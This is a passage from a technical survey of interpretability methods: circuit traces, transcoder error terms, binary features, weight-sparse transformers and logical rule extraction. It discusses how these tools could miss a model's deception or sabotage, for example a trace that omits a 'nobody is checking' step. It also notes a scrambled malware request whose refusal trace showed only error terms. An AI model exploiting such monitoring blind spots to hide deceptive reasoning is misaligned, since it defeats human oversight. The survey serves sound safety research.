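Top-token agreement is the share of prompts on which the replacement model and the original rank the same next token first. This test uses neither frozen attention nor error corrections, so errors can build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues also made the test harder by using only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement can be much higher on easier or narrower material. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a small Qwen3 model on prompts about storing and retrieving an agent's memories.

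The last two measures apply to corrected traces, in which influence can come from features or from error terms. The completeness score is the share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error terms, averaged over nodes and weighted by their importance for the output. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. If a fifth of the influence on every node comes from errors, 64% of the influence along a two-step path stays within features, but only 41% does along a four-step path. On the same example prompt, separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 on completeness, almost as high as the cross-layer version, but only 0.37 on replacement. Their longer paths are a likely reason for the low replacement score.

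Both scores ignore whether an effect is positive or negative, so neither measures the share of the answer that the features explain. Suppose features contribute +3 and −2 to a node and an error term contributes +1. The node's total input is 2, half of which is the error, but the features count for five sixths of the influence. More active features can also raise the replacement score by providing more paths. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, a JumpReLU transcoder had a larger reconstruction error than one with a fixed number of features per layer (32.2% against 27.6%) but a slightly higher replacement score (0.589 against 0.577). The JumpReLU transcoder also had about a quarter more active features.

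Interventions give more direct evidence of causal use. Ameisen and colleagues deleted features in the original model and measured the effect on later features. The effect sizes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the traces predicted. They also compared how the original model and the corrected replacement responded to the same change. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The traces therefore predict nearby effects reasonably well but are a poor guide to long chains.

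These averages come from ordinary text, and coverage can be much worse on unusual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The model refused, but the trace could not show what triggered the refusal.

### What the error contains

Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features in a dictionary reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. If this trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. Whether more features could eventually eliminate it depends on what it consists of.

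An influential analysis from 2024 divided the error into two parts. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error from the original activations:

x − x̂ = Bx + nonlinear error.

The term Bx is the linearly predictable part of the error. If the dictionary lacks a feature that has its own direction, that feature's contribution goes into the error, and a linear map can often predict it. For example, if an autoencoder leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and B predicts half of that, the nonlinear error is 10% of the total variance.

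Across the tested autoencoders, B predicted between 15% and 72% of the error. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active features had less linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well, and learned less interpretable features, than those trained on the linear part. The nonlinear part still affected the model's performance, because each part increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

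Even a perfectly linear feature can produce nonlinear error, so this error doesn't measure the share of the activations that linear features can't describe. Suppose a feature's strength is 0, 0.3 or 1, and the autoencoder discards anything below 0.5. The errors are then 0, 0.3 and 0, which no straight line fits. Engels and colleagues tested part of this explanation by replacing the encoder's strengths with ones found by a slower search. The nonlinear error fell only slightly, so poor encoding explains little of it. It fell further when they allowed more features to be active, which suggests that some of it consists of many weak features that a sparse description leaves out, as would a rule with a few on/off inputs.

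O'Neill and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover more when trained on a narrower subject. They trained autoencoders on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders trained on general text. The medical autoencoders explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity, but a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. This fits the idea that general dictionaries lack many specialised linear features.

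A dictionary trained on conversations involving deception or sabotage might show similar gains. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on general text lacked features for refusal, while those trained on chats had them. But the medical result is no reason to expect such a dictionary to remove the nonlinear part, and nobody has shown whether that part matters for deception or sabotage.

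### Good scores from the wrong features

A dictionary can score well even if its directions are nearly random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose encoder or decoder was either frozen at random values or allowed to change only slightly from them. Those allowed to change slightly explained as much variance as fully trained ReLU autoencoders, and only 6% less than fully trained autoencoders of the same architecture. According to Shi and colleagues, near-random directions also came close to trained ones on several other standard tests. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

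Transcoders can also get the right outputs by the wrong method. In a toy example from Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, the original network computes the absolute value of each input separately. Olah trained a transcoder on its inputs and outputs, but made 5% of the examples the same vector p, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised p and wrote the whole answer at once:

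p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b).

The original network has no such feature. The transcoder learned it because the sparsity penalty makes one active feature cheaper than three.

When the first input falls slightly, from 1 to 0.9, the original network lowers only the first output, but the memorisation feature lowers all three of its outputs. The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input, captures this difference. Penalising mismatched Jacobians during training removed the memorisation feature, although it left some other features slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, but the example shows that an accurate transcoder can misrepresent a network's mechanism.

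Cross-layer transcoders have a further weakness, which is that they can skip intermediate steps. Consider a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer has four neurons,

ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(c − d) and ReLU(d − c),

and the second layer adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. A cross-layer transcoder can get the same result in a single step by giving each of the four inputs that make the expression true its own feature. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 1) is 1 when a and c are on and b and d are off, and 0 otherwise. This feature can write the outputs of both layers, so the second layer needs no features of its own. Cross-layer transcoders trained on an equivalent network do learn such a shortcut, whereas separate transcoders for each layer recover the second step.

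The shortcut is a lookup table in disjunctive normal form. It gives the right answers without computing the two XORs as intermediate results. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the original design would need 21 neurons and the table would need 1,024 features. The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the shortcut, because it depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the dictionary contains.

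Nobody knows how often this happens in language models, where the true circuit is unknown. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in their Copenhagen example. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this interaction. This matters for safety because a model might first represent that nobody is checking and then produce a deceptive answer because of it. A trace that went straight from the prompt to the deceptive answer could predict the behaviour and still omit that intermediate step, which is the clause a reviewer would be looking for.

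### Circuits in plain neurons

Researchers adopted learned dictionaries largely because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Recent results suggest that circuits made of neurons can nevertheless be about as small as circuits made of dictionary features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They kept the most important neurons and replaced the others with their average activations. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and replacing those 200 while keeping the rest removed nearly all of it.

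Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than sparse autoencoders, partly because they used the MLP layer's output, which already mixes the neurons' contributions together. Using the individual neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap.

Arora and colleagues also reproduced a circuit from Anthropic's work. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of a group altered the model's top answer for five of the six. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that the model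 uses meaningful intermediate steps, although the 23 neurons are a hand-picked part of the circuit.

Many transcoder features are copies of single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) searched 13 public transcoders for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron. These "neuron features" were a small part of most dictionaries but accounted for about half or more of the activity in late layers. They were also the most reproducible. In pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, neuron features usually made up more than half of the features that appeared in both. Even a dictionary of a million features had only about 22,000 that reappeared in its partner, close to the 20,480 that the layer's neurons provide if positive and negative activations count separately.

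The remaining features seem to reveal little about how the MLP layer computes. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real layer's. The neuron features alone gave about the same similarity, while the other features alone reached only 0.05. Olah cautions that superposition blurs a layer's Jacobian, so even a good transcoder shouldn't match it perfectly. Still, the comparison suggests that many of the other features help reconstruct the output without corresponding to steps in the computation.

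Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from the most active neurons in each layer, followed by a trained linear map. These models matched the original model's next-token predictions more closely than the transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Part of the variance that transcoders explain may therefore have little effect on what the model does. Neurons were much worse than transcoder features at isolating specific phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, while for neurons the figure was close to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such narrow features. If a warning sign of sabotage is as specific as one of these phrases, a trace through single neurons could easily miss it. A transcoder feature that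 detects it might not correspond to anything the model uses.

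## Replacing graded activations with on and off

A circuit trace multiplies each feature's strength by a weight, so it does not show whether the network's output depends on the exact strength or only on whether the feature is active. An experimenter can test this by binarising the features, which means restricting each to two values, and measuring how much worse the network performs. If performance does not drop much, the exact strengths were not necessary for that task. If it does, the strengths may have mattered, or the experimenter may have chosen the two values badly.

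### Dictionaries with on/off features

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders whose features can only be on or off. They started from a common design, called TopK, that keeps the k largest feature strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. They then replaced every positive strength with 1:

ŷ = D · Binarise(TopK(Ex + b)) + c.

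An active feature therefore always adds the same vector to the output, however strongly the input matches it. Because a step function is flat almost everywhere, its slope can't be used to adjust the weights during training. Quirke and colleagues computed the output with the step function but adjusted the weights using the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve.

Most of the experiments used SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million weights, and values of k from 16 to 128. When a dictionary replaced part of the model, the next-token loss rose more with binary features than with graded ones. This difference doesn't exactly measure the effect of discarding the strengths. The transcoders also had a skip connection, which adds a fixed matrix times x to the output, so some graded information could bypass the binary features and make the difference smaller. However, binary dictionaries are harder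 to train, and a better training method might reduce their loss.

Binarisation made the average feature easier to interpret. To score a feature, a language model wrote a description of it from 40 passages, then used the description to predict whether the feature was active in 100 others. Binary features scored at least as well as graded ones at every layer and value of k.

The advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active. In layer 9, the most frequent binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens, while no graded feature was active on more than a tenth. These very frequent features had no recognisable meaning, and a few of them can dominate a weighted average. Suppose 99 features are each active on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one is active on 50% and scores 0.5. The plain average is about 0.90, but the weighted average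 is 0.57.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the frequent features carry information that graded features would have stored in weak activations. Binary numbers show how this could happen. If a strength is equally often 0, 1, 2 or 3, a dictionary can represent it with one on/off feature worth 2 and another worth 1. Each is active half the time, and the one worth 1 is on for strengths 1 and 3 but off for 0 and 2, a pattern that doesn't match any concept a person would name. If the dictionary worked this way, on/off values would be enough only in the trivial sense that a computer can store any number as bits.

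An analyst can't ignore the features that are hard to interpret. Quirke and colleagues sorted one layer's features by interpretability score into groups with equal total activity, and deleted one group at a time. The deletions had about the same effect on the loss, except for two groups with very high scores, which had a larger effect. Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee an exact meaning. One binary feature with perfect scores responded to "search" and related words but missed some instances of "search". The test didn't reveal these misses because the passages it used as inactive examples were random and rarely contained similar words.

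On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, however, binary features scored better even after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on the main measure. This was a single training run, so it is weak evidence that the problem shrinks in larger models.

### More than two levels

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided the very frequent features by penalising the entropy of the features' activity over a batch of tokens, instead of limiting the number of active features per token. This penalty favours features that are rarely on. In layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, it produced 3,882 features with some interpretable meaning, compared with 2,540 for a TopK autoencoder, but their average score was lower (0.36 against 0.44). The reconstruction error was 1.25 to 2 times that of the TopK autoencoder across the five layers tested.

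Cho and colleagues also tested features with more than two values by combining groups of on/off units into single numbers while keeping the number of dictionary directions fixed. Going from two levels to four reduced the reconstruction error by 30%, and sixteen levels reduced it by 40%. The number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841. They attribute this to the binary dictionary having split continuous attributes into several on/off features, which the extra levels merged again. These results are good evidence that the activations contain graded information, but they don't show that the model uses it, because Cho and colleagues measured reconstruction and not the model's predictions.

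### Why binary features can be better detectors

Binary features reconstruct activations less accurately, but they often do better at sparse probing, where a classifier has to recognise a concept from only a few of the dictionary's features. Quirke and colleagues report these scores for SmolLM2-135M, averaged over three training runs.

| Layer | Graded | Binary | Binary (Gumbel) | Graded, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
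|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

The Gumbel version divides the features into k groups, activates the largest in each, and estimates the training gradient differently. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that makes the model's predictions with the dictionary in place match its original ones. Quirke and colleagues write that binary features did worse before fine-tuning, but their table shows this only at layer 0. In the other three layers, the binary versions did better with or without fine-tuning.

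Both results can hold because reconstruction depends on a feature's size, while recognition depends only on its presence. Suppose a feature has strength 1, 2 or 3, equally often, when a concept is present, and 0 otherwise. A binary feature that outputs 2 whenever the concept is present, and 0 otherwise, has a mean squared error of 2/3 when the concept is present, but it still detects the concept perfectly. Similarly, in Balogh's test on eight GPT-2 neurons, on/off values did as well as graded ones on a yes/no question but worse at predicting a size.

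Binarisation may also remove misleading weak activations. Quirke and colleagues describe a graded feature that responded to documentation inside Python code when strongly active, but to all kinds of text when weakly active. A classifier that uses this feature has to learn to ignore its weak activations.

The rise in loss matters more for the Boolean account than the probing scores do, because it suggests that the network's later layers make some use of how strongly features activate.

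### Step functions inside a model's own circuits

A dictionary only approximates a model, so its errors come partly from discarding activation strengths and partly from approximating the model poorly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by binarising a model's own components. The team at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

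They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with every other node fixed at its average activation. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They stopped when the circuit's loss on the task reached 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss on general code.

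They then put a step function at every node of the circuit:

ψ(x) = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise.

Each node has its own pair of values, ℓ and r, which don't have to be 0 and 1. The candidate starting values were the average activations on each side of a threshold, with thresholds tried a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the node's range. During training, each node's function changed gradually from the identity, which leaves activations alone, to the full step. This is a generous test because it searches for the two values that do the least damage.

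Gao and colleagues report that they could often binarise a task's activations, but the average loss rose from 0.15 to between roughly 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model. Losses of 0.25 and 0.5 correspond to probabilities of about 78% and 61% for the right answer, and an even guess between the two options has a loss of 0.69. The best models therefore kept much of their performance with on/off values, while the worst kept little.

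The models had between 7.4 million and 475 million weights, of which 0.9 to 14.8 million were nonzero. The results were noisy, but larger models tended to be easier to binarise than smaller ones with the same number of nonzero weights. Allowing more nonzero weights at a fixed total size also helped. This is awkward for interpretability, because fewer nonzero weights give smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues don't explain the trade-off. One possible reason is that a model with few connections has to send more information through each one, which it can do by varying the size of the activation. A model with more connections could spread the same information over several on/off nodes.

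### Closing a string

Two of the circuits show where on/off values work and where they don't. In the simpler one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening double quote and another detects an opening single quote.
2. These neurons write to two channels of the residual stream. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of quote, and the "quote type" channel is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
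3. An attention head in a later layer uses the quote detector to find the opening quote, and copies the quote type to the last token.
4. A positive value makes the model predict a closing double quote, and a negative value a closing single quote.

This is close to Boolean logic. The quote detector computes "double OR single", the quote-type value only needs the right sign, and rounding either should not change the answer. But the number of values needed depends on the text. Two are enough for this task because every example is inside a string. Ordinary code needs a third, because the channel that the attention head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere.

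### Counting brackets

In the other task, the model has to close a Python list with "]" if the list is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The circuit starts with an on/off feature that detects opening brackets. An attention head then gives every token the same weight, so it computes the average

h = (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens),

up to a constant factor. The size of h represents how deeply the list is nested. A later attention head compares h with a threshold, and if h is larger, the model writes "]]".

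A threshold of 0.15 illustrates how this can go wrong.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | h | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment containing "[" | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ] |

The extra tokens in a long list dilute the average, and a stray bracket in a comment inflates it. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that both would cause mistakes, then confirmed it. In tests on lists of up to about 70 elements, h fell as the list grew, and the full model, not just the circuit, began to close nested lists with a single bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. A rule such as "IF the list is nested, THEN write ]]" would fit the short examples but would not predict these failures.

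The circuit has on/off inputs and a nearly on/off output, but it computes the output by counting opening brackets. For a text of 20 tokens, h exceeds 0.15 if at least four tokens are opening brackets, and an OR of ANDs needs 4,845 terms to express this. The circuit is more naturally described as a vote whose threshold depends on the length of the text.

Binarising h at the model's own threshold would hardly change the choice between "]" and "]]", because the next step already applies that threshold. A circuit can therefore pass a binarisation test without computing a short logical formula. One threshold is not enough over a wider range of text, where Gao and colleagues found that a node in this circuit takes three distinct values, one each for text outside any list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. They also found attention channels whose values grow steadily through the text,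 so that the model attends more to recent tokens.

### From small circuits to large models

A binarised circuit is informative about the full model only if the model uses it. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories and found that the search can produce circuits the model doesn't use. In one nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she".

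In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. All the examples used for the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The search often found only this shortcut, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have been doing something else. Drori set unused nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues used average activations, which may produce more faithful circuits. The bracket circuit has stronger support than most because its predictions held in the full model.

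It is also unclear how far the results apply to dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a short on/off condition can describe when a single weight matters. A language model wrote each condition as a small Python function, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". A condition succeeded only if keeping the weight just where the condition held prevented at least three quarters of the damage from deleting the weight everywhere, and keeping it just where the condition failed prevented at most a quarter. The condition also had to keep working on new text.

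About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. These figures are probably too low because the conditions could only refer to nearby tokens. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit failed badly when its condition could use only the current token, but passed when the condition could also use the previous eight. Pythia's low figure doesn't rule out logic over learned features, since single weights may be the wrong unit to test in a dense model. A successful condition describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

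Training large weight-sparse models is currently impractical because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model to imitate a dense one on a narrow set of inputs, and they name deception and refusal as possible subjects. So far they have tried this only on simple coding tasks. In one task, they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

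None of these binarisation experiments involves refusal, deception or sabotage. The coding tasks also favour on/off values, because each has two possible answers and a clear rule for choosing between them. A refusal may depend on graded values. An experimenter could test this by binarising the features that lead to a refusal and checking whether the model's decisions change on borderline requests, where rounding is most likely to affect the outcome.

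## Extracting logical rules from trained networks

Binarisation can show that a circuit works with on/off values, but it doesn't produce a formula. Rule extraction produces an explicit one that combines conditions with AND, OR and NOT. Researchers can derive it from the network's weights, its activations, experiments that change the activations, or its inputs and outputs alone. The less directly they use the weights, the easier it is to find a formula that predicts the network's behaviour without describing how the network computes it.

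### Reading a formula from the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on formulas they had chosen, then tried to recover the formulas from the weights. Their main example has 16 on/off inputs, one hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons, and one output. The formula joins eight pairs of inputs with OR:

(x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃) OR (x₅ AND x₁₂) OR …

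Each input belongs to exactly one pair. The trained weights look disordered until one places the two inputs of each pair side by side and separates the neurons that raise the output from those that lower it. Among the neurons that raise the output, the two inputs of a pair have almost identical weights. The neurons with positive weights for both inputs form the pair's "feature channel".

| Pair | Neurons in its channel |
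|---|---|
| x₃ AND x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₉ AND x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ AND x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Every neuron in the first channel computes roughly ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b), where b is a learned number. If both inputs are on, all six neurons activate and the network outputs "true".

The channels overlap, so a single neuron can respond to two inputs that are not a pair. Neuron 4 also belongs to the channel for x₀ AND x₄, so it responds when x₃ and x₄ are on. But x₃ and x₄ share only neurons 0 and 4, so they produce a weaker signal than a real pair, which shares six. The neurons that lower the output also help. For example, neuron 3 has positive weights for both x₃ and x₄, so it becomes active and cancels the false signal. Its weights for x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so it interferes much less when that real pair is on.

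A simple algorithm can use this pattern to recover the formula. For each input, it takes the absolute values of the weights into the hidden layer and finds the other input whose absolute weights correlate most closely with these. Ignoring the signs makes paired inputs match in both kinds of neuron. When a network had enough training data to learn its formula well, the algorithm recovered nearly every pair. There are about two million ways to pair up 16 inputs, so this is far better than chance.

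The algorithm assumes that the formula consists of pairs, and nobody knows in advance what kind of formula a language model might use for refusal. The inputs are also separate on/off values, whereas a language model's features overlap. Adler and colleagues describe their first steps towards networks with an embedding layer as limited, and the ICLR 2026 version, *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, still covers only small networks. In a further test with four inputs per AND, errors began once there were as many ANDs as hidden neurons, although in theory a wide layer can compute many more ANDs than it has neurons.

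*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) reverse-engineers a two-layer transformer using its activations as well as its weights. The model reads ten clauses such as "x₀ OR NOT x₂", with at most five variables, and decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all ten. It was right 99.76% of the time.

The first layer gathers the two terms of each clause at one token. In the second layer, only 34 of the 512 MLP neurons matter for the answer. Each tends to be active when particular assignments satisfy the clauses. Five variables have 32 possible assignments, so the 34 neurons together can check them all. If any of these neurons is highly active, the model answers "satisfiable", so the last step is an OR.

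Palumbo and colleagues wrote two sets of rules for these neurons. The simpler set describes each neuron as an OR over a list of assignments. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that turn a neuron off.

| | OR rules | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas with at least one neuron's state wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Model's answer changes when the rules replace the neurons | 0.3% | 1.3% |

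The OR rules describe the neurons less accurately but preserve the model's answers better, probably because an OR rule never fires on an unsatisfiable formula. If the lists together cover all 32 assignments, the OR rules solve the task perfectly and give a different answer from the model only when the model is wrong, which is about 0.24% of the time. Rules can therefore match a model's answers because they solve the same task, so a match is weak evidence that the neurons follow the rules.

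In the replacement test, Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as on if its activation exceeded 0.5, but on/off values were enough only when they set the "on" neurons to 2. Without this boost, the OR rules changed 13.5% of the answers and the trees changed 24.9%. The formula also scales poorly. Checking every assignment takes 32 cases for five variables but over a billion for 30, and much faster methods for this problem exist.

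### Fitting rules to activations

In larger networks, researchers usually record which inputs activate a neuron, then look for a rule that predicts when the neuron is active. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) searched for logical combinations of labelled concepts that matched those inputs.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a transformer with 25 million weights that predicts legal moves in Othello. It fits a decision tree to each MLP neuron. Each path through the tree has up to four yes/no conditions on the board and ends in a predicted activation. A path to a high activation is an AND of its conditions, and joining these paths with OR gives a formula in disjunctive normal form. For example, one path might be "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", which makes C0 a legal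 move along that diagonal.

In layer 5, the trees had an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. They predicted activations better than a sparse linear regression on the same inputs, which suggests that many neurons do more than add up the board features. Trees given linear probe readings instead of the true board did about as well. This is good evidence for logic over linearly readable features, in a model whose task has explicit rules. The trees fit best in layers 5 and 6, which compute the legal moves.

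Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-described neurons with their trees' predictions. The model still mostly predicted legal moves, whereas deleting the same neurons made it do so far less often. But a tree with four levels of questions can output up to 16 values, so this test doesn't show that two values, on and off, would have been enough.

In a narrower experiment, Singh and colleagues tested individual rules. They picked a line of three squares that made a particular move legal and deleted the neurons whose rules matched that line. The deletion should make the move less probable when it is legal along that line, but not when it is legal along a different one.

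| Share of positions in which the move's probability fell | Matching line | Different line |
|---|---|---|
| below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

These figures exclude the 12 squares next to the centre, where the results were worse. The difference between the columns shows that the model uses the neurons roughly as their rules predict. But in about two thirds of the positions with the matching line, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so Singh and colleagues infer that the model can also predict the move in other ways.

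Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, extracted rules for a whole decision instead of a single neuron. Their largest model is DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, trained to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. For each label, they choose the neurons that best separate it from the others and give each neuron a threshold t. They score a neuron by

purity = (share of the label's tweets with activation at or above t) + (share of other tweets with activation below t),

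which is 1 for a useless neuron and 2 for a perfect one. Each on/off pattern of the chosen neurons becomes an AND, and a decision tree then shortens the resulting list.

Rules from the last layer labelled 80.58% of the test tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model. They contain 114 ANDs, with an average of four to six conditions each, and negation is rare. The similar accuracy doesn't show that the rules closely match the model's predictions, because two classifiers that are each wrong on 19.4% of tweets could disagree on as many as 38.8% if they make mistakes on different ones. Geng and colleagues did measure agreement with the network on four small benchmarks, where it was between 90% and 93%. On one of these, XOR, the extracted rules averaged 10.8 ANDs with about seven conditions each, although two ANDs of two conditions are enough.

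The rules' accuracy also rose steadily with depth, from only 38.9% at layer 1. By the last layer, individual neurons are close to encoding the label, so a short formula over them reveals little about how the model reached its decision.

Geng and colleagues interpreted the neurons by masking words in the tweets and noting which ones switched a rule off. The main rule for sadness in the last layer depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". Using these words alone to detect sad tweets gave an F1 score of 0.50, compared with 0.30 for a standard emotion dictionary. (F1 combines the share of sad tweets found with the share of flagged tweets that are sad, and 1 is perfect.) Much of the rules' success therefore depended on something the words didn't capture. Masking input words also doesn't test whether the model uses the chosen neurons.

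### Rules for attention

Most circuit traces take attention as given. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to explain it in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head and described each learned feature by pairs of features in the head's input.

Their basic rule has the form "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", meaning the output feature activates at "speaks" if a Canadian city appears earlier. They read candidate pairs from the weights using two scores, one for how strongly "speaks" attends to the city and one for how much the city then promotes the output feature. A full description joins many such pairs with OR. About 100 pairs were enough to describe most features well, but the descriptions got worse in later layers.

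The test was fairly easy because it left out weak activations and near misses. It used only the inputs that activated a feature most strongly and random inputs that didn't activate it at all.

Many features also have exceptions. One first-layer feature is active at "com" if "://" appears earlier, as in a web address, but the word "twitter" suppresses it. This happens because a head's attention weights add up to 1, so attention to "twitter" leaves less for "://". If "://" receives 0.8 of the attention from "com" and has a promotion score of 0.119, it contributes 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095. If "twitter", whose score is −0.007, receives 0.6 of the attention and "://" receives only 0.3, the total falls to 0.3 × 0.119 − 0.6 × 0.007 = 0.032.

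Friedman and colleagues write this as a rule about absence, similar to AND NOT, but the mechanism is graded. When they added one to four copies of a suppressing word to the start of a text, each copy lowered the feature's activation further. They also found features that respond to how often a word appears. Their estimates of how common the exceptions are range from over a quarter of features to a majority.

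Analysts can easily miss such exceptions because they usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and these rarely contain the suppressing word. The same would apply to a safety feature that an unusual phrase switches off.

### Removing and restoring parts of a circuit

Interventions can show how the parts of a circuit combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the connections between GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP layers into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs.

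The experiments compare two prompts that differ in one detail and lead to different answers. A removal experiment runs the model on the original prompt but replaces one connection's value with its value from the altered prompt. A restoration experiment runs the model on the altered prompt but restores one connection's original value. The table shows the output of a gate with two inputs, each of which contributes 1 if it is intact.

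| Gate | Neither input intact | One intact | Both intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Removing one input moves the gate from the last column to the middle one. This changes AND and ADDER but not OR, because the other input is enough to keep an OR gate on. Restoring one input moves the gate from the first column to the middle one, which changes OR and ADDER but not AND. Chen and colleagues therefore count a connection as AND if only removal reveals it, OR if only restoration does, and ADDER if both do. Most earlier studies used removal alone, so they tended to miss redundant parts of a circuit. Using removal alone could also lead a safety researcher to conclude that a component plays no part in deception when a second component does the same job.

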